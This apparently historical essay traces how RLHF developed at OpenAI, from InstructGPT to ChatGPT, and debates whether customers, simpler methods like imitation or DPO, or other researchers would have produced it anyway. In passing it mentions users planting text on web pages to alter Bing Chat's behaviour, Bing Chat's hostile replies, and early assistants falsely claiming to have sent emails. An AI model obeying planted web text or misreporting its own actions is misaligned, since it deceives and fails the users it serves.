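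Ouyang said in the Arize interview that right after OpenAI released GPT-3 through the API, some members of the alignment team thought of applying their existing techniques to it. Lowe said in the same interview that Christiano, then the team's manager, wrote the document proposing the project. Ouyang also said they had been working on the method for a while "with slightly different motivations". The team mainly wanted models to behave as people intended, and better models were sometimes a side effect.

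Ouyang's talk puts the idea slightly earlier. In Andresen's summary, a colleague suggested a more user-friendly way to work with the models when OpenAI was about to launch the API, rather than just after the launch. Either way, few customers had used GPT-3 for long. Complaints from companies that tried it before the launch could still have prompted the idea, but the alignment researchers would almost certainly have noticed the same problems when they used the model themselves.

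In these accounts, no customer or member of the product staff asks the alignment team for RLHF. But the accounts all come from alignment researchers looking back, who may remember their own part best, and OpenAI's product staff seem to have left no comparable account. Welinder, who had helped write the launch post, co-authored the InstructGPT paper, so the two sides were at least working together by then.

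The paper's description favours the researchers' version. Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team and named Lowe and Leike as the team leads. This fits Christiano's statement that Lowe's work became a separate team, since Lowe told Arize that the alignment staff had split into one group working on current models and another on longer-term problems. Nine of the paper's 20 authors are primary authors, and four of those nine (Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano) had also co-written the summarization paper.

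The alignment researchers had their own reasons to want API customers, whatever those customers thought they needed. Ouyang and colleagues complained that alignment research had been rather abstract, and they valued the chance to test a technique on a system people were using for real work. They also still saw RLHF as a building block for debate and amplification.

### What customers actually received

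OpenAI added the first instruct models to its API in January 2021, about seven months after the API launched. It had trained these models only to imitate answers that labelers had written, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Customers could choose them as a beta alongside GPT-3. When OpenAI removed the waitlist that November, it listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements.

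On 27 January 2022, the instruct models became the API's default. OpenAI announced that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and presented RLHF as the core technique. In a footnote, it said that the models on the API had used the same human feedback data but a "slightly different" training method. OpenAI later disclosed that this method was supervised fine-tuning on labelers' own answers and on model outputs that had received the top score, 7 out of 7. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, some of which OpenAI may have trained with PPO.

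| Date | Model on the API | Further training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | None |
| January 2021 | First instruct models, in beta | Imitation of labelers' answers |
| January 2022 | Instruct models as the default | Imitation of labelers' answers and top-rated outputs |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | RLHF with a reward model and PPO |

The date RLHF entered the product therefore depends on how the term is defined. If RLHF includes any training that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs, it was in the product by January 2022. If it requires a reward model and reinforcement learning, it may not have reached customers until text-davinci-003, which was released in the same month as ChatGPT. Many people outside OpenAI missed this distinction at the time because the paper and the deployed models shared the name InstructGPT.

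Leike told VentureBeat that API customers with access already preferred the instruct models to GPT-3, and about half of the API's traffic was going through them before they became the default. That is a stronger sign of demand than any labeler's rating, because developers were choosing the models for their own purposes. They could also keep using GPT-3 after the default changed.

In the same article, Sutskever said that "from a simple market perspective" the safer and more aligned models were doing much better. In March, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) listed the commercial value of basic safety research among the company's main findings. Both statements came after the models had proved popular, so they help explain why OpenAI continued the work but are weak evidence of why it began.

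### The InstructGPT paper

The March 2022 paper describes the full version, with PPO. Customers supplied most of its prompts, mainly through the Playground, a web page where people could try models by hand. OpenAI told Playground users that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues did not use text from customers' finished products. They removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, filtered personal information out of the training prompts, and kept users in the test set out of the training set.

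At first, customers were not writing the kind of instructions the researchers needed, so the researchers asked labelers to invent some. These included prompts based on the uses that applicants had described when joining the API's waitlist. OpenAI trained the first instruct models on labelers' answers and put the models in the Playground, where customers began typing such instructions themselves.

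| Stage | Training prompts | Source of prompts | What labelers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Customers and labelers | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Customers and labelers | Ranked four to nine outputs |
| PPO | About 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing, since the reward model gave the scores |

The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three, because this saved computing power and because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

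Customers' needs also influenced what the models learned. About 46% of the prompts for the reward model asked for writing and 11% for brainstorming, while only about 18% involved classifying text or answering questions. Academic datasets favour these last two tasks because a program can check the answers. A team without customers would probably have relied more on such datasets and trained a model for tasks few people wanted done.

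As a side effect, models trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which could have put customers off. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would prefer unaligned models if it was large. Christiano had raised much the same worry in his 2017 slides.

Their remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original training into PPO. The model then maximised

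average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] over its own answers + γ × average of [log π] over ordinary text

The first part of the training objective is the reward with a KL penalty, measured here from the supervised fine-tuned model. The second part is higher when the model assigns high probability to text from the original training data, and γ sets the weight of this part. With γ at zero, only the first part remains. Adding the second part recovered most of the lost test performance. The model beat GPT-3 on one test but still lagged behind it on two reading tests and on translation. Raising the KL penalty instead greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the two reading scores the researchers checked.

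In the best-known result, labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when given a carefully written introduction that included examples. Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour trying to write the best one, and Almeida won. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had this introduction.

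The gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed explicit limits more often, such as a request for two paragraphs or fewer. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but not otherwise, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. It did not improve significantly on tests of bias. InstructGPT improved most in the ways a paying customer would notice first, as would be expected of a model trained to do what its users ask.

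These preferences came from labelers rather than customers, and the labelers had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone. In addition, the prompts came from people already using instruct models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

The training took far less computing than GPT-3's. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and PPO took 60, or about 1.6% as much as GPT-3. That percentage leaves out the work of labeling and the failed or exploratory runs. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. That argument would appeal to any company selling access to a language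 model, including one with no interest in AI risk.

### Did customers ask for RLHF, or for models that did as told?

Customer demand cannot have been the origin of the method, because the GPT-2 paper on human feedback appeared nine months before the API opened. The summarization paper came out three months after the launch, but work on it had probably begun by October 2019, since Irving helped with earlier versions before he left for DeepMind that month.

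The prospect of selling to customers could have made OpenAI's managers more willing to fund the later work on RLHF, even before the company had any customers, but it does not explain the 2017 work, which came before OpenAI had built the first GPT. OpenAI was courting Microsoft as an investor in early 2019, and a company that plans to sell language models can foresee that buyers will want models that follow instructions.

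The launch post is further evidence that OpenAI had the method before customers were asking for it. In the post, the company told developers that they could improve the API's performance on a specific task by "learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". Each customer would adapt a model to its own task, whereas the alignment team later trained one model, InstructGPT, to follow almost anyone's instructions.

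The later history suggests that customers cared about results, not how OpenAI trained the models. They adopted the instruct models of 2021, which were trained only on examples, and those of early 2022, which were trained on examples and highly rated outputs. OpenAI had a working PPO version by the time it published the InstructGPT paper but did not make it the default. If customers had badly needed reinforcement learning in particular, OpenAI would have had good reason to give it to them sooner. Whatever PPO added to simpler kinds of training, the demand for it was less urgent than the demand for models that followed instructions.

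Christiano once seems to have made a similar argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on the 2023 post that he had long thought RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano replying that if this were so, more people interested in AI's capabilities would already be working on it, though Habryka warned that he might be misremembering. In the post, Christiano still maintained that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". His earlier argument assumes that companies quickly find whatever would make them money, which Google's slow adoption gives some reason to doubt. But if Christiano was right about the bottom line, customer demand was too weak to bring RLHF into the product by itself.

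Demand from the early customers was not very independent of OpenAI either. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI chose its API users from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's networks, so some of the people whose requests shaped the model may have known its developers.

### Would it have stayed a research result without paying users?

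Customers probably did more for RLHF's adoption than for its invention. Before the API, the team's best language result was a model that summarized Reddit posts well, and OpenAI had no obvious use for it. The API gave the team a model that outside developers were struggling with, a large supply of varied prompts, and a way to find out whether people preferred the new version. Andresen reports that InstructGPT turned out to follow instructions in other languages and do some basic coding, and that Ouyang suspected this was because customers used the API in diverse ways.

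The product also gave managers who did not share the alignment team's concerns a reason to support its work. Ouyang and colleagues noted in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them, usually to suit a specific purpose rather than to advance alignment research. Even without the alignment team, a product team at OpenAI would very likely have done some of this in 2020 or 2021. It would have started by collecting good examples, as was ordinary practice, and examples were enough to make the instruct models of January 2021 useful to customers.

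Google is a partial test of what happens without paying users. It was not selling access to LaMDA, and it stopped short of training the model with reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that customers lead a company to take that last step, but for most of 2022 OpenAI's API customers were also mostly using models trained without reinforcement learning.

The main evidence that customers were not necessary comes from Anthropic. In 2021 its researchers proposed language assistants as a testbed for alignment research, which Ouyang and colleagues described as concurrent with their own work. Anthropic then trained assistants with RLHF before it had a product to sell. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, so this was not an independent discovery, but it suggests that people with the group's aims would have extended the method from summaries to general assistants without paying customers, as long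 as someone funded them.

The API's customers did not make RLHF famous. Lowe said in the Arize interview that the model underlying ChatGPT had been available for much of 2022 but became popular only when people could use it for free as an assistant.

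## Would a simpler training method have done the same job?

For most of 2022, OpenAI's API customers used models that it had trained without reinforcement learning. If those models were nearly as good as the RLHF versions, OpenAI could have built much the same product without RLHF. Its use of the method would then have depended heavily on the researchers who championed it, but the product would have depended on them less. If the simpler models were clearly worse, any company selling a language model would have had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, even if nobody there worried about AI risk.

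In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that imitation learning, a simpler method, "works nearly as well" as RLHF, and that other improvised techniques could fix many obvious problems. He was answering critics who accused RLHF researchers of speeding up dangerous AI, and the claim helped his defence because a method that adds little can't have sped up AI much. The claim also reduces the credit his group can take for OpenAI's products.

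### InstructGPT against imitation

Ouyang and colleagues compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a supervised baseline of the same size, a copy of GPT-3 trained only to imitate labelers' example answers. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 73.4% of the time (±2 points). In the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a difference of about 1 between the rewards for the two models' outputs.

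This is a clear advantage, but the figure measures how often people preferred InstructGPT, not how much better they thought it was. A model whose answers were usually slightly better could get the same figure as one whose answers were usually far better. The result is therefore compatible with Christiano's "nearly as well", but it doesn't prove him right.

InstructGPT had more human help than the baseline, because it also learned from labelers' rankings of outputs. Nobody knows how well the baseline would have done if OpenAI had paid labelers to write more answers instead of ranking outputs. But the baseline also got some help from RLHF, because the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose its final version. Those scores predicted people's preferences better than the usual measure of prediction error, and a team that used only imitation would not have had them.

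Imitation did better on toxicity, a measure that matters to a company selling a chatbot. When the models continued text from a standard set of toxicity prompts, labelers rated the supervised baseline the least toxic. They also liked its continuations least and found them the least natural. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken text, which may explain the low toxicity.

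### FLAN and T0

Another possible substitute was to train a model on existing academic datasets with instructions added, which needed no new labels. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from a separate research project, both did this in 2021. For example, a collection of film reviews marked positive or negative becomes training material once someone adds an instruction such as "Say whether this review is positive". The model then learns to give the answer in the dataset. Neither project collected preferences between a model's outputs, fitted a reward model or used reinforcement learning.

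Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on each collection. FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0 had 96 million, so they sampled about a million from T0 to keep the amounts similar. They again used the reward model to choose the best version of each model. For FLAN, the scores levelled off after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that longer training would not have helped much.

Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the supervised baseline only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. They preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79%. FLAN and T0 did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written introduction.

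These results mainly reflect differences in training data. The supervised baseline was also trained without reinforcement learning, and it beat both models because it had learned from prompts and answers closer to what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark and seldom contain as wide a variety of requests as real users make. A company could have fixed both problems by collecting better examples, without RLHF.

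The percentages are also less exact than they look. If labelers had judged everything by one consistent standard, the Bradley-Terry formula would let us multiply the odds to predict how often InstructGPT would beat FLAN. InstructGPT's odds against the baseline were 0.734/0.266, or about 2.8, and the baseline's odds against FLAN were 0.702/0.298, or about 2.4. The product is about 6.5, so InstructGPT should have won about 87% of the time, but it won 78%. Ties or chance may explain part of the difference, but labelers probably liked different things about different models.

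### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Ouyang and colleagues suggested trying simpler methods that imitate only some of the outputs labelers had compared, but reported no results for them. OpenAI was already selling models of roughly this kind. One of them, text-davinci-002, was available by March 2022 and was trained to imitate example answers and top-rated outputs. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model and released it that November. Both started from GPT-3.5, a newer base model than GPT-3.

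Imitating only the outputs rated 7 out of 7 discards information that RLHF uses. Suppose labelers rate four answers to the same prompt 7, 5, 3 and 2. Imitation uses only the first answer, while a reward model can learn from all six pairs of answers, including what makes an answer bad. If the best answer to a hard prompt gets a 6, imitation doesn't use that prompt at all.

A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained that imitation also limits how good a model can get. If training treats all good enough answers alike, the model never learns to do better than a typical one of them. PPO can keep pushing the model towards higher scores, but the model may then exploit the reward model's mistakes.

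Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 soon after the newer model came out. Scale had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result, but its findings were mixed. The models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2% of the time. The difference of 11 reviews could be due to chance.

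Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as the older model was with examples. This was the improvement OpenAI's customers had needed, but a developer who had already written good examples would have gained nothing on this task.

Text-davinci-003 was also better at rhyme than text-davinci-002 and came closer to a requested metre, but it wrote more. Its summaries of the opening paragraphs of 60 long Wikipedia pages were about 65% longer. When Scale asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 used 42 words on average and text-davinci-002 used 23. Scale thought the extra text usually helped. Lambert's RLHF Book, the online version of his textbook, lists a bias towards length among the known difficulties of RLHF, so some of the new model's apparent quality may have come from its longer answers.

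PPO may not explain all of these differences. According to OpenAI documentation that a commenter quoted under Christiano's post, the company's models generally used the best datasets available at the time, so models trained in the same way might have had different data. OpenAI had at least eight months between the two models to collect better examples and comparisons. If it did, comparing the two models directly overstates the benefit of PPO.

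The opposite error is also possible. If some of the top-rated outputs came from models trained with PPO, then text-davinci-002 learned part of the effect of RLHF by imitating them. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* made this point about the model's odd habits, such as its tendency to repeat the same few answers, which it would then have copied from models trained with RLHF.

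The post is a correction by a researcher who had attributed the model's habits to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, none of whom pointed out the mistake. A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accused the company of deceiving its readers, though a reply argued that OpenAI had not explicitly lied and had only made the mistake easy to make. The confusion suggests that a model trained by good imitation can look a lot like one trained with RLHF. This is weak evidence, because few people outside OpenAI had used one of its PPO models and could have noticed a difference.

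One developer, who had used the API on most days for about a year, commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002, and that the improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was "decidedly less clear". Christiano had seen comparisons of the two models and called the effect real but modest. These accounts suggest that PPO, which was used to train text-davinci-003, made an already useful model somewhat better.

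### Why did ChatGPT succeed?

Oliver Habryka thought RLHF had done far more than that, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. In the comments on Christiano's post, he wrote that it was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of developers and made it much easier to try. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT surprised them. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

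Christiano was right that RLHF was not the only important difference. Habryka had a better argument about control. He thought RLHF could train a model for a wider range of goals, and that writing example conversations to prevent every kind of bad answer would have been much harder. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their makers could not stop them from saying controversial things, while Christiano thought they had failed because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Christiano also guessed that OpenAI had written example conversations for ChatGPT, but he agreed that supervised fine-tuning was the worse method.

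Other commenters compared the models. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, checking whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and found the results unimpressive, but noticed the day ChatGPT was released that it was much better at dialogue. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, which had come out a few days earlier. A third was most impressed by how long ChatGPT stayed coherent, and someone replied that it seemed able to take in more text at once, which is unrelated to RLHF.

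A free chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and trained only on good conversations would settle the question, but none of the commenters had used one. The closest example was Character.AI, a service that let people talk to invented characters. One commenter believed that it relied mostly on prompts and imitation of role-play, and people seemed impressed with it. But nobody in the discussion knew how its base models had been trained, and those models might have gone through RLHF too.

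Habryka and Christiano could both have been right, since ChatGPT may have needed both free access and training that made it safe to offer to the public. A commenter gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each founder is responsible for the whole company in the sense that it would not exist without them, so adding up their contributions counts the company twice. In ChatGPT's case, free access certainly mattered, since GPT-3.5 had been on the API for months without causing a sensation. It is harder to say whether imitation alone could have made the model fit for the public.

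### The argument from Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search chatbot also known as Sydney, which soon became notorious for its hostile replies. Habryka saw it as a test of what happens without RLHF. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of OpenAI's RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was the difference between "an economically viable and unviable product". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot.

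This argument depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the model. Even if the guess was right, Microsoft may have used imitation badly. Another commenter noted that Bing Chat repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training alone, the model would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

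Bing Chat also searched the web, which ChatGPT did not do at the time. Some users planted text on web pages, hoping Bing Chat would find it and behave differently. ChatGPT did not face this kind of attack, so comparing their failures is not entirely fair.

The episode exposed a weakness in the case for simple substitutes. Tests on ordinary tasks measure how well a model usually does, but a company with a public chatbot must also worry about people trying to make it misbehave. One model might embarrass the company far more than another with nearly the same average accuracy. One commenter guessed that RLHF makes good answers only modestly better but is considerably better at preventing bad ones. Another replied that this advantage matters less to someone who generates five answers and keeps the best.

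This would explain why developers saw little difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 while Habryka thought RLHF was essential for ChatGPT. However, there was little direct evidence for it in 2022. In the InstructGPT tests, the supervised model was the least toxic. But those tests are weak evidence of how well RLHF could prevent bad answers, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first and, in most cases, to follow instructions even when the result could be harmful.

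### Evidence since 2023

The case for imitation got stronger for a while in 2023. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough, and RLHF would be mostly unnecessary.

Lambert thinks the paper drew the wrong lesson. In the RLHF Book, he agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on popular tests of chat quality. But he argues that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta would not train its chat models on such a small dataset alone. He also objects that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can now teach base models to write out long chains of reasoning, after which they do better on many other reasoning tests.

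The mathematics example shows that later training can teach more than style. It does not show that human feedback is necessary, because a program can check the answers. Lambert writes that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than supervised fine-tuning, citing Kirk and colleagues (2023) and Chu and colleagues (2025). But Chu and colleagues also used rewards that a program could calculate, so their results are stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than for learning from human preferences.

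Lambert also recalls that after ChatGPT many papers claimed to approximate RLHF with limited supervised fine-tuning. He says later research repeatedly found that RLHF and related methods were hard to do without for the best performance. He wrote a textbook on RLHF, so he is not a neutral judge, but he acknowledges that RLHF requires far more computing, data and time than supervised fine-tuning.

### Keeping the comparisons and dropping PPO

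A developer can also keep the human comparisons and simplify the training that follows. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model learns to imitate those. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents this as a natural step between supervised fine-tuning and full RLHF. Google did something similar with LaMDA, using predicted ratings to select training conversations.

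Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, goes further and removes the separate reward model. It uses a mathematical property of the KL penalty. The model that maximises the average of r − β log(π/ρ) gives each output a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). Rearranging this gives the reward of an output in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r = β log(π/ρ) + a constant for each prompt

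The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels out:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))]))

A developer can therefore adjust the language model directly to raise the probability that this formula gives to the labelers' choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made answer A 20 times as likely as it was at the start and answer B half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3.0 and −0.7, and their difference multiplied by β is 0.37. The formula then gives a 59% chance that a person prefers A. If the labeler did prefer A, further training will widen this difference.

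| Method | What people provide | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | No | No | First instruct models, 2021 |
| Training on academic datasets | Nothing new | No | No | FLAN and T0, 2021 |
| Imitation of top-rated outputs | Example answers and ratings | No | No | text-davinci-002, 2022 |
| Rejection sampling | Comparisons or ratings | Yes | No | LaMDA, in part, 2022 |
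| DPO | Comparisons | No | No | Tülu 3, 2024 |
| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons | Yes | Yes | text-davinci-003, 2022 |

DPO would have appealed to OpenAI in 2020, when reinforcement learning made its summarization work so expensive, but nobody had published it yet. Its derivation also starts from the objective that RLHF researchers were already using. DPO therefore shows that OpenAI could in principle have avoided PPO, but not that a company with no interest in learning from preferences would have found an easier method.

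### RLHF in current training

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the usual procedure has changed. In 2022 and 2023, developers followed InstructGPT's sequence of supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, developers of open models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 had settled on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Companies that kept their methods private used many stages of RLHF.

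In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made reinforcement learning for reasoning the centre of the process with its model R1. According to the RLHF Book, this stage took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model, but developers have since greatly increased the share of computing they use for such training. By June 2026, Lambert and Timbers were describing a further change, in which developers train many specialist models and use several of them to teach a single model.

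In Lambert's account, preference training remains one of the three main kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers improves its work on problems such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that people can recognise but find hard to define, and it improves ability to a smaller extent. RLHF and related methods still dominate preference training, where no program can check the answer and example answers don't show a model what to avoid.

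## How much later would RLHF have come without this group?

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His group did the work before it mattered commercially, and he expected others would have done it once it did. He saw two benefits in being early. Researchers could start sooner on the problems RLHF leaves unsolved, and companies could adopt a clean, flexible method instead of an improvised one "with no knob to change the reward function".

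RLHF has an advantage when developers want to change a model's behaviour. With a reward model, they can change the labelers' instructions, collect new comparisons and train again, whereas developers who rely on filters, prompts and hand-picked examples may have to rework each of them. So the group may have changed which methods companies used, even if it brought RLHF forward by only a short time.

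### No rival pipeline before ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka disputed that RLHF was bound to happen soon. By his count, a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and in that time no other lab focused on AI capabilities set up its own RLHF pipeline. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same teams at OpenAI. The gap between the GPT-3 paper and ChatGPT was two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

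He also thought that defenders of RLHF research had changed their position. He wrote that in two years of arguments, people had told him that their work made a difference and might well not happen otherwise. If they now said that anyone would have done it, they would escape the blame for speeding up AI but also lose much of the credit. Christiano avoids this problem because he claimed only to have made RLHF earlier and cleaner, but he gave no figure for how much earlier.

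Christiano was "pretty skeptical" that nobody else would have done RLHF. He thought that if other companies had never adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, and "it won't be from no one trying". This fits Google's approach with LaMDA, which ranked replies by predicted human ratings. Google may therefore have said nothing about RLHF because it saw no need for reinforcement learning yet, rather than because nobody there could have thought of it.

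Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organizations that had no connection to Christiano. Such teams appeared soon after ChatGPT. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., July 2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons, fitted reward models and used PPO. The paper came out less than eight months after ChatGPT, so a rich company could move quickly once RLHF mattered commercially. But Meta could copy the method from the InstructGPT paper, which takes less time than inventing it.

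### Would John Schulman have done it?

Christiano argued that without this group, John Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had helped invent PPO and led the team that built ChatGPT. Christiano reasoned that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 with or without RLHF, and had similar taste in methods.

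Schulman's account supports the part about GPT-3. In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-2 had impressed him but left him unsure how much language models would change. He and his team switched to working on them only after GPT-3. They built WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. People tend to ask follow-up questions, so they decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built the chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training by early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year.

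None of those decisions required RLHF, but Schulman's team made them at a company that already had it. The team's first language project borrowed heavily from the alignment group. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to imitate people using a browser, fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers, and got their best results by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang co-wrote both *WebGPT* and the 2020 summarization paper.

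ChatGPT also depended on the alignment group's work. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as "a sibling model to InstructGPT". Schulman told Patel that the instruction-following models were OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project while his team was building the chat assistant, and that OpenAI used the whole instruction-following setup to train its first assistants based on GPT-4. He said those assistants were so good that people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team later combined the instruction data with its own chat data. We can't tell from this history what he would have built without the alignment group's work. The group had also borrowed from him, since it used his PPO algorithm.

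Schulman described something close to a substitute for RLHF. When Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to imitate exactly, because some are beyond its abilities. Without reinforcement learning, the developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and the model learned from the corrections. Schulman called this "non-trivial" and said it would look a bit more like reinforcement learning than ordinary imitation does.

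He also partly credited the chat format. Labelers found it hard to judge what counted as a helpful completion of a text, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Early versions of the assistant claimed to have sent emails or offered to call an Uber, and about 30 examples were enough to correct this. A team without RLHF could have made both improvements. So Christiano's phrase "something else equally good" is believable, at least for an assistant that people would have enjoyed using. It is less clear whether such an assistant would have held up as well against users trying to make it misbehave.

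Habryka objected that Schulman himself cared about safety, so Schulman was poor evidence that someone without that concern would have done the work. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because "John wants to make useful stuff".

There is good evidence that Schulman was interested in safety before any of this work. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei and Christiano among his co-authors. His later career also suggests this interest. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he had overseen OpenAI's safety work as head of alignment science. When he moved to Anthropic that August, he wrote that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. A biography from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered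 AI, lists scalable oversight among his interests at Anthropic. This research aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge, and Christiano had hoped RLHF would lead to it. Schulman left Anthropic after only about six months and, according to Fortune (2025), joined a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

But his interest in safety may not have been his reason for this project. When he explained to Patel how he came to build a chatbot, he talked about follow-up questions, help with coding and models that were easier to use. He did say that RLHF felt "very safe", since a model trained that way only tries to write a message that people will approve of, but he was answering a question about the risks of future training, not explaining why he had chosen the method.

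Habryka was right that Schulman wasn't an outsider, but his guess that an argument would have persuaded Schulman is hard to believe. Christiano had thought about AI risk at least as much as Schulman had, and he heard the same argument from Habryka more than once without being persuaded.

Schulman's case also shows that the answer depends on who is assumed to be absent. If Christiano alone had never joined OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei would still have been there, and Irving was keener than Christiano to start with language. If the RLHF teams and their leaders had all been absent, Schulman would have been the obvious person to take up the work. If OpenAI had hired nobody with an interest in AI safety, Schulman might have been absent too, and the method would probably have had to come from another laboratory.

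### What the history of science suggests

Sociologists have long used simultaneous discovery to argue that individuals matter less than they seem. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus and natural selection, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, someone will probably combine them.

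Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), where he suggested that many discoveries with a single author would also have had several if the first publication had not stopped the others. He had examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which involved exactly two discoverers. On his view, the absence of a second inventor of RLHF is only weak evidence that nobody else would have invented it, because anyone who was close could have read OpenAI's papers and stopped.

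Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, offered a model that makes discovery look less inevitable. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. The chance that exactly k people reach for a given apple is about

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

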